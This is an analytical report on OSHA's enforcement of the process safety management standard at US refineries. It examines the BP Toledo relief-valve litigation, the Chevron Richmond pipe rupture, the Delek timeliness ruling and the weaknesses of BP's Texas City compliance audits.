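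A citation is an allegation that an employer can contest. Barab used the Toledo case in his testimony to show how little the industry had learned, but most of OSHA's allegations in it were dismissed. A team had inspected the refinery from September to December 2009 as part of the campaign, and 65 alleged willful violations, with $2.8 million in proposed penalties, went to a hearing. The judge threw out all but five, as reported in Business Insurance's *All but two citations related to oil refiner's hazardous chemicals vacated*, and only two were left by the end of the case. Toledo was unusually large and heavily contested, so this doesn't mean that most of the campaign's citations would have failed. But the 1,017 citations are what inspectors alleged, and OSHA's published totals do not show how many survived settlement or trial.

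### The chemical plant program and the merger of 2017

In July 2009, while refinery inspections were still under way, OSHA began a pilot program for other plants covered by the PSM standard. The U.S. Department of Labor said it wanted quick inspections at a large number of randomly selected sites. Instead of the fixed list, inspectors used a small number of secret, changing questions, with different sets for ammonia refrigeration, chemical processing and other sites such as storage facilities. They also had to check whether the plant had corrected any process safety violations from the previous six years.

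By November 2011 the pilot had produced 173 inspections with citations and about $5.5 million in proposed penalties. These inspections averaged 8.4 citations and $31,600 in penalties, less than half the refinery figure. About 40 percent of the violations fell under rules other than process safety, such as those on respirators and electrical equipment.

The same five elements accounted for 79 percent of the pilot's process safety citations, almost exactly the refinery share. According to ISHN's *OSHA issues new national emphasis program for chemical facilities*, OSHA's head, David Michaels, said the pilot had found many of the same problems as the refinery campaign. This is somewhat surprising, because more than 40 percent of the pilot's inspections were at ammonia refrigeration plants, which are much simpler than refineries. Very different companies may well neglect the same duties, but the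 similarity could also come from the standard itself and the kind of questions OSHA asked. In that case, the figures are weaker evidence about refineries in particular.

In November 2011, OSHA's *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* extended the chemical program nationwide and this time required states with their own agencies to take part. It did not cover refineries. The refinery campaign's last inspections were over, so for the next five years no national program of planned inspections covered refineries in federal jurisdiction.

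The 2017 directive, which took effect on January 17, brought refineries back into OSHA's inspection program. OSHA gave two main reasons. First, refineries had continued to have serious accidents since 2010, including a ruptured heat exchanger that killed seven workers, and the agency had brought 24 major enforcement cases against refineries over the same period. Second, the refinery campaign had used a great deal of staff time per inspection, while the chemical program had reached more plants with less staff time.

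Refineries now get the shorter kind of inspection. The national office sets a yearly target for the number of refineries to inspect and lists them in random order, and local offices work down the list. Refineries inspected under the program in the past three years are removed from the list, and those in the voluntary program are still exempt from planned inspections. Inspectors use the secret questions on a selected unit, and can draw on the old fixed list of questions if they decide to look further. These inspections are less thorough than those in the original campaign, but refineries can no longer assume they will be inspected only once.

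The 2017 program was created in the final days of an administration and has continued since. National Law Review's *OSHA Updates Its Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals Instruction* reports that a later 103-page OSHA instruction on process safety reaffirmed it. OSHA still listed the directive among its national emphasis programs in October 2025, and its index of active programs still had a heading for process safety management in May 2026.

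## Why is it hard to prove that a company broke a performance-based rule?

When a company contests a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), OSHA must prove that workers were exposed to the hazard, that the employer knew or should have known about it, and that the employer broke the terms of the standard. If a scaffold has no planks, a photograph might be enough to prove the last point.

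Violations of the PSM standard are seldom easy to prove. The standard requires a hazard analysis to "identify, evaluate, and control the hazards", but does not state how much risk may remain. It also requires equipment to follow accepted engineering practice without defining the phrase. OSHA did not offer a definition until 2013, 21 years after the standard took effect, and borrowed it from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineers' organization. OSHRC, the commission that reviews OSHA citations, first ruled on the phrase in *Secretary of Labor v. BP Products North America, Inc* (2018).

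When a rule is this open-ended, the commission asks what a reasonably prudent employer in the same industry would have done. Common industry practice is relevant but not decisive. OSHA therefore needs engineers who can testify about good practice, and the company's own engineers usually know the plant better than OSHA's witnesses do.

### Why governments write rules like this

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work that they control. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or actions, such as planks on a scaffold. A performance-based rule, in this scheme, limits a result that an inspector can measure, such as workers' exposure to a chemical. A management-based rule requires the company to analyze its own hazards, plan how to deal with them, and often carry out the plan. The paper classes the PSM standard as management-based.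 OSHA calls the standard performance-based, but it sets no measurable result for an inspector to check.

One argument for management-based rules is that they suit problems where results are hard to measure and companies differ a great deal. Process safety fits both conditions. Major accidents are too rare to serve as a measure of safety, and the PSM standard covers more than 25,000 facilities, from refineries to drug factories, so no single technology would suit them all. The companies also know their own equipment far better than the government does.

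A company's interests only partly overlap with the public's. Coglianese and Lazer modeled this as a choice in two stages, planning and then implementation. In their model, a company carries out its plan only if doing so makes money or loses less than the penalty it expects for not doing so. Suppose a hazard analysis recommends a larger relief pipe that costs $1 million and would save the company $400,000 in expected accident losses. The net cost is $600,000, so a company that looks only at money won't install the pipe unless it expects a penalty larger than that. If the chance of a citation is one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $6 million. Before 2016, the maximum fine for a single willful violation was $70,000.

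Enforcement can also make the planning worse. A company that expects the government to hold it to its plan has a reason not to look for hazards that are expensive to fix, or to leave them out of the plan. The regulator therefore has to judge whether the plan is good as well as whether the company follows it. This has been hard for federal meat inspectors, who work under a similar rule. They were present in every plant, but most could check only whether staff followed the plan, not whether it was sound. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete.

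Regulators could write more detailed criteria for plans, which would make the plans easier to judge but remove the flexibility that justifies this kind of rule. Coglianese and Lazer noted that agencies commonly compromise by keeping the binding rule general and putting the details into nonbinding guidance. In process safety, much of the detail comes from engineering codes that the industry helps write.

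### A relief valve with a 4 percent loss

A dispute about relief valves shows what happens when OSHA tries to enforce one of those details. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel reaches the valve's set pressure. If the set pressure is 100 pounds per square inch (psi), the valve stays open until the pressure at the valve has fallen to about 93 psi, because manufacturers typically ship these valves with a gap of 7 percent between the opening and closing pressures. Engineers call this gap the blowdown, which is unrelated to the blowdown drum at Texas City.

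A pipe called the inlet line connects the vessel to the valve. While the valve is shut, the pressure is the same at both ends of the pipe. Once the valve opens, friction in the pipe lowers the pressure at the valve. If the pipe loses 4 psi, the valve has 96 psi and stays open. If it loses 8 psi, the valve has only 92 psi and closes. The flow then stops, and without friction the pressure at the valve returns to 100 psi and the valve opens again. This rapid opening and closing, known as chatter, can destroy the valve and release hot hydrocarbons.

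| Loss in the inlet line | Pressure at the open valve | Margin above closing pressure (93 psi) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 psi, the limit in the industry's guide | 97 psi | 4 psi |
| 4 psi | 96 psi | 3 psi |
| 5 psi, BP's limit from October 2009 | 95 psi | 2 psi |
| 7 psi, BP's earlier limit | 93 psi | None |

These margins assume that each valve closes exactly where its manufacturer intended. One of BP's own specialists called the manufacturers' figure a "soft number".

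The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, set the 3 percent limit in 1963. In 1994 it changed "shall" to "should" in its guide and added that an engineering analysis "may permit increasing the allowable pressure loss above 3 percent". A separate code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers kept "shall" for the same limit, but in a non-mandatory appendix.

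OSHA's case against the 4 psi valve was that 3 percent was the only accepted practice. It argued that no refinery could properly use the exception in the API guide, because the guide gave no method for the engineering analysis and an API working group had tried and failed to devise one. OSHA's expert, Cassandra Hamlin, had managed a study of relief valves for API in which seven refineries reported 45 releases caused by unstable valves. She testified that the electric power industry's research institute had spent $30 million trying to predict which valves would chatter, and had concluded that there were too many variables. If nobody can predict chatter, it makes sense to require the same generous margin everywhere.

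A refiner would reply that "should" is a recommendation and that API had reaffirmed the exception twice. A loss of 4 psi is well below the blowdown. BP's expert, Georges Melhem, testified that refineries commonly accepted losses of up to 5 percent in valves already in service, because replacing the pipe means shutting down and restarting the unit, which is itself dangerous. The Texas City explosion happened during a startup, so refineries had a safety reason to avoid the work as well as a financial one.

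The engineering evidence did not clearly favor either side. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's 1998 guidelines called the 3 percent rule an oversimplification, because some pipe layouts cause chatter at lower losses and others don't at higher ones. But they kept it as the accepted practice until someone developed a better one.

### The ruling on BP's Toledo refinery

OSHA made this argument against two BP refineries. In July 2012 BP agreed to pay $13 million over violations OSHA alleged at Texas City in 2009. According to an OSHA fact sheet, the agreement left 30 citations, grouped into 22, for inlet losses between 3 and 5 percent to be litigated. A citation for the 4 psi valve would have been among them. The same question was already before a judge in the Toledo case.

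At Toledo, OSHA cited 11 valves with calculated losses of 3.2 to 8.8 percent. It took the figures from a consultant BP had hired to check all 1,800 relief valves at the refinery. The judge dismissed these citations because she thought OSHA was turning a performance-based rule into a specific one. API and two other trade associations filed briefs when the case went to the review commission.

OSHRC ruled on September 27, 2018, eight and a half years after the citations. It held that a 3 percent limit is an accepted practice but that OSHA had not shown it to be the only one. The API guide allowed an exception based on analysis without requiring any particular method, and the commissioners reasoned that an exception nobody could use would serve no purpose.

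But the commission did not approve BP's 7 percent limit. Melhem's firm had advised BP in December 2008, nine months before the inspection, to lower it to 5 percent because 7 percent left no margin. Five of the 11 valves were above 5 percent even after the consultant revised its figures. One of the three commissioners, Cynthia Attwood, would have upheld the citations for those five. The other two refused because OSHA had insisted throughout that 3 percent was the only acceptable limit, so BP had never had to defend any other number. But Attwood thought both sides had argued about BP's own limits. OSHA would probably have had a better chance with those five valves if its citations had clearly included a fallback.

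This reasoning would have made the 30 Texas City citations hard to sustain. All three commissioners rejected the idea that 3 percent was the only accepted practice, and Attwood also found that OSHA had not discredited BP's 5 percent limit.

The ruling makes it hard for OSHA to write a citation, because the law requires the agency to describe the violation "with particularity". If OSHA names a number, the company can reply that other numbers are acceptable too, and if OSHA leaves the number out, the company can object that it does not know what it did wrong.

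### Why the other Toledo citations failed

Most of the other citations that reached the commission also failed, and for a variety of reasons.

| What OSHA alleged | Result |
|---|---|
| Five relief valves were too small or had too much back pressure | Dismissed. BP admitted the defects, but the rule allowed it to run the equipment with interim safeguards and document compliance after the repair |
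| A valve on a butane drum was too small | Dismissed. The evidence did not show that the drum was in service at the time of the inspection |
| Nine heat exchangers lacked relief devices | Dismissed. The code allows devices to be elsewhere in some circumstances, and OSHA did not show that those were absent |
| Pipes connected the firefighting water to other water systems | Upheld as two serious violations with one penalty of $7,000 |
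| BP had not acted on reports that nine buildings were vulnerable to an explosion | Dismissed. BP had done what the reports recommended |

The judge upheld five citations, all about defective valves, but the commission then dismissed them. The two violations that remained at the end were ones the judge had thrown out.

The citations about firefighting water succeeded because OSHA could point to a missing document. The standard requires a company with equipment built to outdated practices to "determine and document" that it is safe, so OSHA did not have to prove that the old design was dangerous. BP's expert agreed that nobody would build a new refinery that way. A few months before the inspection, a BP audit had called for a hazard analysis of the firefighting water connections, and BP produced none. The same audit helped BP avoid a finding that the violation was willful, because the audit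 had set a date for resolving the problem and BP had already begun removing the connections.

The ruling on the nine buildings is the most worrying part of the decision. BP had to resolve the recommendations of its own hazard studies, but its 1994 and 1995 reports had recommended only that it "consider" reducing the risk to these buildings and take a "measured response". By 2009 BP had put film on the windows, secured the light fittings and reviewed how well the buildings would withstand a blast. OSHA argued that this did little about the danger of collapse. The commission replied that it could measure BP's compliance only against the recommendations, because OSHA had worded the citations that way. It is therefore much harder to prove a violation when a company writes vague recommendations for itself than when it writes firm ones.

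The commission pointed out that OSHA had not cited the separate provisions that cover the quality of the hazard analysis itself. To prove a violation of those provisions, OSHA would have had to show that the analysis was inadequate, which again means judging the plan.

Inspectors sometimes avoid this kind of judgment by checking for a particular document, but the resulting citations can fail too. At Toledo, they cited BP for not having the manufacturer's data form for one pressure vessel. The standard requires certain information about equipment but doesn't mention the form, and a BP manager testified that he found the information in other records within 30 minutes. The judge dismissed the citation.

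### OSHA's guidance on accepted practice

While the Toledo case was pending, OSHA issued a memorandum in June 2015 on how its inspectors should handle disputes over accepted practice, then replaced it in May 2016 with *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2016). The new memorandum clarified the earlier wording without changing the policy. It confirms that employers choose which accepted practice to follow, but a company's own standard counts only if it represents recognized and generally accepted good practice.

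If a company departs from a "shall" in the code it has chosen, OSHA presumes a violation, and the company can try to explain why its approach is still good practice. If it departs from a "should", OSHA does not presume a violation, and the inspector has to work out whether the company's approach is acceptable. Because API changed "shall" to "should" in 1994, the inspector had to judge whether the loss at the 4 psi valve was acceptable, where previously the refiner would have had to justify it.

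This gives the committees that write engineering codes considerable influence over enforcement. In the memorandum, OSHA tells inspectors to alert the national office if a code seems to have become less protective, and the agency has sometimes decided that a published practice was no longer good enough. After Toledo, though, it would have to prove this with evidence about the specific equipment.

Under the memorandum, a company that meets a published code but ignores its own stricter rule can still be cited under other parts of the PSM standard, for example for not following its written inspection procedures. This is reasonable, because the company may have adopted the stricter rule to control an unusual hazard, but it also gives companies a reason to write weaker standards for themselves.

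Industry mainly objected to OSHA treating one published number as binding. BP argued that this amounted to adding a requirement to the standard without formal rulemaking. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, noted that an interpretation like the 2016 memorandum cannot change what the regulations require. In EHS Today's *Petroleum Refineries*, Christopher Bacon, one of BP's lawyers in the Toledo case, said, "Simply because OSHA claims something is RAGAGEP doesn't make it so." In his view, OSHA also cannot second-guess how an employer chooses to comply. That goes further than the ruling, in which the commission noted evidence that a limit above 5 percent was not good practice in 2009. OSHA can still challenge a company's choice, but it must prove that the choice was bad.

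### Paperwork or protection

The Chemical Safety Board thought the problem lay in the standard itself as well as in how OSHA argued its cases. OSHA intended the standard to set goals, but in practice it works mainly as a list of tasks to complete, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014). The board acknowledged that some parts do set goals, but objected that neither the federal standard nor California's version specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or requires it to show that its safeguards work.

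The board's example came from Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, where a corroded pipe burst in August 2012. The vapor cloud engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped, and about 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment. Chevron's technical staff had recommended replacing the whole pipe with a more corrosion-resistant metal. In 2006 the company carried out a management of change review, as the rules required, but replaced only a small section and left the part that later burst in service. Regulators did not cite Chevron for narrowing the review, because the rule requires a company to review a change but not to adopt the safest option.

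This criticism fits duties such as certifying a procedure or holding a review better than it fits the mechanical integrity rules, which require a company to correct defective equipment. But the Toledo case shows that even under those rules, much can depend on who sets the acceptable limits.

Defenders of flexible rules reply that detailed rules would soon be wrong for many plants. OSHA chose the phrase about accepted practice partly because some commenters on its 1990 draft warned that published codes can be out of date. The draft also required companies to correct defective equipment before using it again. Commenters objected that this would force shutdowns, which can themselves be dangerous. Amoco, which then owned the Texas City refinery, pointed out that companies sometimes used interim measures to keep equipment within safe limits. OSHA changed the rule to allow such measures, and BP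 later relied on that clause to defeat the citations for the five defective valves at Toledo.

A flexible standard can also incorporate new engineering knowledge without a new regulation. When API revised its relief valve guide in 2015, refineries could use the new version immediately. The CSB described the standard as static, and that criticism is fair for older equipment. When a code becomes stricter, OSHA does not require companies to upgrade existing equipment unless the new code expressly applies to it. Companies only have to determine and document that the old equipment is safe.

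Coglianese and Lazer accepted that the conditions that favor management-based rules also make it harder for the government to decide what good management is, but they thought such rules could still be the best choice where the alternatives were no better. The CSB preferred a safety case system, in which the company would have to show the regulator that it had reduced its risks far enough.

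## Why did known hazards stay unfixed?

Refineries often knew about a dangerous condition for years before it led to an accident or a citation. Their own engineers had found it, documented it and recommended a fix. Paragraph (e)(5) of the PSM standard is meant to get such recommendations acted on, but it covers only those from a process hazard analysis and lets the company refuse them. A 2016 federal appeals court ruling also made the paragraph harder to enforce.

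### The duty to resolve recommendations

In *Delek Refining, Limited v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, the appeals court judge Elrod (2016) noted that a process hazard analysis occupies five to twelve skilled engineers and managers full time, generally for four to six weeks. Paragraph (e)(5) then requires the employer to have a system for addressing the team's findings promptly, resolve the recommendations "in a timely manner" and document how it did so. The employer must also write a schedule for any work, complete it "as soon as possible" and tell the employees it affects.

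OSHA treats a hazard analysis team's recommendation as resolved if the employer has adopted it or justifiably declined to. If a team recommends a second high-level alarm on a tank, for example, the refinery can install one or record that an automatic shutoff already gives the same protection. Allowing employers to decline is sensible because the teams make mistakes. A refinery violates the rule if it neither adopts a recommendation nor justifies declining it.

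The standard sets no deadline for fixing hazards. In the Toledo case, OSHA argued that "timely" meant one to two years at most, depending on how complex and dangerous the problem was. But many refinery repairs have to wait for a turnaround, a planned shutdown for maintenance. Turnarounds in the crude unit at Chevron's Richmond refinery came four or five years apart, so a repair that missed one could wait years for the next. Meanwhile, people change jobs, and sometimes the refinery changes owners.

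### Open items at Texas City and elsewhere

According to the CSB, BP's auditors found in 2001 that Texas City had not closed 9 percent of the hazard analysis recommendations made there since OSHA began requiring the analyses. Some of the open recommendations dated from the first analyses in 1993, and 15 percent were overdue. A 2004 audit found that 20 percent of the refinery's open process safety items were overdue.

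The overdue figures probably understate the problem, because an item with a distant due date can stay open for years without being overdue. The two audits also seem to have counted slightly different things, so the rise from 15 to 20 percent is only weak evidence that the backlog was getting worse, though it clearly persisted.

One unresolved question bore directly on the deaths in 2005. After BP studied the risk of major accidents at its refineries, someone asked on a company network whether trailers used during turnarounds should be placed differently or made explosion-proof. Staff at Texas City also identified this as an issue, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone there had resolved it before the explosion. But clearing the backlog of hazard analysis recommendations would not have been enough to prevent the accident, because none of the unit's analyses had identified the danger of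 overfilling the tower.

Other refineries had similar backlogs. Nearly a third of the hazard analysis citations in OSHA's inspection campaign were for failing to address recommendations. OSHA said that refineries were not resolving findings at the rate it expected of large employers.

### Ten years of advice at Richmond

The pipe that burst at Richmond on August 6, 2012 carried light gas oil from the crude unit's distillation tower at about 640°F. Sulfur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel and gradually thin the pipe wall, a process called sulfidation corrosion. It often thins a wide area evenly, so a pipe can burst where other kinds of corrosion would cause a small leak.

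The speed of this corrosion depends heavily on the metal. Carbon steel, which Chevron used for this pipe, corrodes 125 times as fast as stainless steel, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013). Carbon steel with very little silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast as carbon steel with more. Some older manufacturing specifications set no minimum for silicon, so neighboring pieces of the same line can thin at very different rates. The 52-inch piece that burst contained 0.01 percent silicon, and the elbow next to it contained 0.16 percent. Chevron had historically measured the line's thickness at fittings such as elbows, but to find the thin pieces it needed to measure every piece, known as 100 percent component inspection.

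The oil was also becoming more corrosive. In 1991 Chevron stopped using equipment that removed hydrogen sulfide from this stream, without a management of change review. The sulfur content of the refinery's crude oil rose by nearly 85 percent between 1984 and 2012. The 52-inch piece lost about a third of its wall between 1976 and 2002, and another 57 percent of the original thickness in the next ten years. At its thinnest point, the wall measured 0.03 inches, down from the original 0.322.

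During those ten years, Chevron staff recommended more inspection or a better metal at least six times.

| When | What staff recommended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An inspector found the thinning in the 52-inch piece and recommended replacing the line with a more resistant steel at the 2007 turnaround | Managers praised the discovery as "a save", but nobody measured that piece again |
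| February 2006 | A team of engineers and inspectors recommended continuous monitoring of the whole line | Chevron put experimental sensors on a different part of it. They proved unreliable, and nobody inspected the line by hand instead |
| 2007 turnaround | The unit's inspector recommended replacing the whole line | Chevron replaced only the part downstream of the pumps |
| September 2009 | Corporate metallurgists recommended measuring every piece of high-risk lines. The refinery's own specialists proposed replacing this one instead | Planners refused the replacement, and nobody did the inspection |
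| 2011 turnaround | A review before the shutdown, and then the unit's inspector and metallurgist, recommended a better metal | Planners put off replacing the 52-inch piece until the next turnaround, scheduled for 2016 |

The inspector had proposed replacing about 700 feet of pipe, but the 2006 management of change review authorized only part of that work for the 2007 turnaround. The review's description of the change covered the whole line and named the corrosion problem. However, planners had cut the scope of the turnaround, and the attached documents authorized work only between the pumps and a heat exchanger.

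Chevron had another warning in January 2007, when a different carbon steel pipe in the same unit failed from sulfidation corrosion. The resulting fire injured a worker, and the authorities told nearby residents to stay indoors. Chevron told Contra Costa County in writing that it had upgraded the metal, but it had upgraded only the piece that failed. The county's inspectors oversee the refinery under a local safety ordinance.

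### Why the planners said no

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later found that planners had judged requests for turnaround work against fixed criteria. Inspection data suggested that the pipe would last until 2016, so replacing it did not qualify, and the planners did not make an exception on the corporate metallurgists' advice. It was reasonable to want evidence, since a refinery cannot replace every pipe that worries an engineer. But most of the measurements came from fittings that corroded slowly, and the metallurgists had specifically warned that such measurements could miss the thin pieces.

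In 2011 even these data predicted that the pipe would thin below Chevron's alert level of 0.14 inches before the next turnaround. An engineer had calculated that one small part of the line could safely be as thin as 0.036 inches. Chevron applied that figure to the full length of the 8-inch line and lowered the alert level to 0.10 inches, which allowed the pipe to stay in service. According to the board's report, an industry guide gives a default minimum of 0.11 inches for pipe of this size, and using that minimum should have prompted a discussion about replacing the pipe.

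Staff could have appealed to the unit's manager but never did. No senior manager was responsible for making sure the refinery followed the metallurgists' advice. Managers reviewed a dashboard of 26 process safety indicators every week, but it did not track whether the refinery followed that advice. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board made a recommendation about the lack of a formal process for carrying out such advice, and it accepted Chevron's response in December 2017 (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2017).

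California's version of the PSM standard required companies to resolve recommendations from hazard analyses, but all of this advice came from inspectors and metallurgists, so the requirement probably did not cover it. The 2009 hazard analysis of the crude unit did not list corrosion as a possible cause of a rupture in this line. It listed suitable metal, effective maintenance and inspection, and extra wall thickness as general safeguards against corrosion, but nobody evaluated whether they were adequate. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2017) reviewed Chevron's response, it noted that the company's hazard analysis teams did not usually consult corrosion experts, so they identified this kind of damage only if a member happened to know about it. In 2011 county inspectors examined how the refinery's hazard analyses had considered safer designs and found that the analyses met the county's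 guidelines.

### The fire and the citations

On August 6, 2012, an operator found the pipe leaking. Managers kept the unit running while firefighters stripped off insulation to find the source, which may have made the leak worse. Some firefighters thought the oil was at about 130°F. A few people recommended shutting down the unit but left the decision to the managers present.

The pipe then burst, and a cloud of vapor engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen of them got out before the vapor ignited about two minutes later. The other, a firefighter inside a fire engine, escaped through the flames in protective gear. Six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks, roughly 15,000 local people sought medical treatment for problems such as chest pain and shortness of breath, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

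In January 2013, Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, issued 25 citations alleging serious and willful violations, with nearly $1 million in proposed fines. Seventeen of the citations related to the Richmond fire, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In Cooperation with Cal/OSHA, CSB Releases Technical Report on Corrosion*. The same release reports that a pipe sample from Chevron's El Segundo refinery, whose crude unit is nearly identical, had lost up to 60 percent of its wall thickness. Cal/OSHA also found nine temporary clamps and fittings on leaking equipment at Richmond, some without a permanent repair for as long as seven years (Insurance Journal, 2013).

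Cal/OSHA did not cite Chevron for failing to evaluate its safeguards, for narrowing the 2006 change review, or for not reviewing the effect of the extra sulfur. The only citation about the hazard analysis concerned dangers from neighboring units. On the first two points, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed gaps in the regulations, and it cited those gaps in arguing for a different regulatory system.

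That explanation fits the sulfur less well, because the rules did require a review of changes to process chemicals and technology. The board also thought Chevron had failed to follow the industry's own piping inspection code. Chevron might have replied that the total sulfur in its crude stayed within the unit's design limit.

### The Delek ruling

A case about a refinery in Tyler, Texas, centered on the duty to resolve recommendations. Delek Refining bought the refinery from Crown Central in April 2005. OSHA inspected it in 2008 and issued citations that August. A judge found 16 unaddressed items, five of them marked high priority, from six hazard analyses made between 1994 and 2004. He also found ten unresolved items from a 2005 compliance audit.

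Delek argued that the seller had done the analyses and had led it to believe that nothing was outstanding. It also argued that OSHA's citations came too late, because the Occupational Safety and Health Act bars them more than six months after "the occurrence of any violation".

In April 2015 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission upheld the citations by two votes to one in *Secretary of Labor v. Delek Refining, Ltd*. The majority reasoned that the standard required Delek to act as well as keep records. It held that the violation continued, and OSHA could still cite it, because workers remained exposed to the hazards every day that Delek did nothing. The majority also held that the duty stays with the process when a refinery is sold. Delek could have done its own review and reached different conclusions, but it had not. The dissenting commissioner thought the commission first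 had to establish whether Delek was legally responsible for Crown's obligations.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out both citations on December 29, 2016. Judge Elrod's opinion held that the violation occurs when a company fails to act promptly, and that OSHA's six months to issue a citation start then. The court relied on a 2012 decision by another appeals court about an employer that had not recorded injuries within the required seven days. If the violation continued until the company fixed it, OSHA could issue citations over twenty-year-old recommendations, and the time limit would mean little. OSHA acknowledged that its interpretation had no end point.

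The 2012 decision left room for an exception when a company keeps exposing workers to danger, for example from unsafe machines. OSHA argued that leaving recommendations unresolved was similar. The court sided with Delek because OSHA itself accepted that employers could justifiably decline a recommendation. If the company did not have to remove the hazard, the court reasoned, leaving it in place was not a continuing violation of this paragraph.

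This reasoning is less convincing when a company has already accepted a recommendation. The paragraph also requires employers to complete actions "as soon as possible", and the audit provision requires them to document that they have corrected deficiencies. The court quoted both requirements but relied mainly on the words "address", "resolve" and "determine and document".

### The incentive to wait

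After the ruling, a company may be less likely to be cited for an old unresolved recommendation than for a recent one. Suppose a team recommends a larger relief valve in January 2020. If two years is the longest that counts as timely, the refinery is in violation from January 2022, and OSHA has until July 2022 to cite it. If OSHA inspects at random about once every three years, the chance that an inspection falls in those six months is about one in six. After that, OSHA may no longer be able to cite the company for ignoring the recommendation, even if the valve is still too small.

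The penalty was also a weak deterrent. Delek faced a fine of $6,300 for all 16 hazard analysis items, or about $400 each. The legal precedent mattered much more. In Arent Fox's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects OSHA's Attempt to Evade Statute of Limitations*, Mark Dreux, who argued the case for Delek, called the decision "hugely important" and expected courts to keep making OSHA justify late citations. The Louisiana Law Blog interpreted the decision as leaving only a duty to address and resolve findings in a timely manner.

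OSHA still has some ways around the limit. The court did not rule out the "discovery rule", under which the six months start when OSHA discovers a violation or should have discovered it. OSHA had not raised this argument against Delek. The rule could make a large difference, because companies keep their hazard analyses at the plant and OSHA usually sees them only during an inspection. Inspectors can also cite the hazard itself under another part of the standard, for example if a pipe is thinner than the acceptable minimum. The Louisiana Law Blog pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency has more time to enforce its parallel RMP rule, because the limit for Clean Air Act violations is five years.

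## Can audits reveal what a written program hides?

OSHA may visit a refinery only once every few years, so the most regular check on a process safety program is the company's own. Paragraph (o) of the PSM standard requires a compliance audit at least every three years to verify that the company's procedures and practices are adequate and that people follow them. At Texas City, an audit that properly checked both would have found that the startup procedure contained no warning about overfilling the tower and that operators regularly departed from the procedure.

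At least one person on the audit must know the process. The standard does not require the auditors to be independent, so a refinery can use its own employees, including the people who run the program. The employer must write a report, promptly decide how to respond to each finding, and document that it has corrected the deficiencies. It also signs a certification, but only that it has evaluated its compliance, so a refinery with many serious findings can truthfully sign.

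The report stays at the plant, and OSHA sees it only by asking for it. The company must keep only the two most recent reports. EPA's RMP rule has required nearly the same audit since 1996, according to EPA's 2026 proposal to amend the rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*. During the refinery campaign, OSHA's fixed list of questions for inspectors included how refineries had dealt with audit findings.

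A written audit finding can later hurt or help the company. In the Toledo case, the same BP audit helped OSHA prove a violation and helped BP show that the violation was not willful. A company therefore has good reason to record a problem it intends to fix, but may prefer auditors who leave out a problem it doesn't.

### BP's audits of 2001 and 2004

BP audited the Texas City refinery's process safety program in 2001 and again from March 8 to 12, 2004, a year before the explosion. According to the CSB, the auditors had process safety experience and came from other BP sites, so BP did more than the standard required. Each audit lasted a week and followed a protocol written by BP's refining group. The auditors checked every element of the standard, though not in every unit, and focused more on management systems than on what people in the refinery did.

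In 2001 the auditors reported that some operating procedures were out of date and did not match practice in particular units. They recommended a comprehensive audit of the procedures in every unit. They also found that staff had made several changes without a management of change review, and that the refinery was slow to act on lessons from accident investigations.

The 2004 auditors found that many relief valves had no sizing calculations or other engineering documentation. The refinery had known this for about ten years and still had not finished correcting it. The auditors also found that changes went ahead before the required approvals, that new managers and supervisors lacked specific training, and that the refinery had no formal way to pass on what it learned from accidents.

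The 2004 audit also found that the refinery had not defined the safeguards listed in its hazard analyses in enough detail. The auditors noted that the refinery planned to address this with layer of protection analysis, which estimates how much each safeguard reduces the chance of an accident. Such an analysis might have led the refinery to question its reliance on one gauge and one alarm to keep the distillation tower from overfilling. But the refinery had redone the unit's hazard analysis in 2003, and the next one was not due until 2008.

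Both teams examined parts of the program in the unit that later exploded. The 2001 audit covered the unit's hazard analyses and accident investigations, and the 2004 audit added operating procedures, mechanical integrity and several other elements. Neither team's findings named the unit.

### Why the auditors missed the unit

The focus on management systems probably mattered most. An auditor can confirm that a procedure exists, that a manager has certified it and that operators have been trained on it without learning how they start the tower. The refinery's computer records showed that operators filled the tower beyond the range of its gauge in 15 of 19 startups. If the proportion was similar before the 2004 audit, an auditor who compared one randomly chosen startup with the written procedure would have had roughly a four in five chance of seeing the problem, and one who compared two would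 have had a chance above 95 percent.

An auditor who saw how full operators ran the tower might have recorded only that they were not following a procedure, without understanding why. But that would still have been a finding about this unit, and managers would have had to explain why operators ran the tower that way.

A week was also very little time to audit Texas City, which had about 30 process units. The standard has 14 elements, so there were about 420 combinations of unit and element to check, or 84 per working day. Even ten auditors working ten hours a day would have had only 500 hours. OSHA's later campaign spent about 1,000 hours on an average inspection, most of it on selected units. Sampling is unavoidable at this scale, but a small sample gives little evidence about the units that auditors did not examine closely.

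It is less clear that more independence would have helped. The auditors worked for BP, but they reported plenty that embarrassed the refinery. They probably did share BP's assumptions, and BP's workbook for siting trailers, for example, could have misled them. But the industry guideline behind the workbook had the same fault and might have misled an outside auditor too.

The Baker Panel was more critical of the company's audits. It had concerns about the auditors' qualifications, the scope of the audits, BP's reliance on its own staff and the limited review of findings. It thought BP used the audits mainly to check that it had the management systems the law required, and not to find out whether those systems were making the refineries safer.

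Failing to correct known problems was at least as serious as failing to detect them. The auditors gave their results to the refinery's leader and its safety departments, who drew up the plan to correct the problems. The same people were therefore responsible for the deficiencies, the remedies and the deadlines. Many items were overdue. The 2001 auditors had warned about outdated procedures, yet the refinery was still using one for the March 2005 startup. The CSB concluded that BP's auditors had already identified many of the deficiencies that caused the accident.

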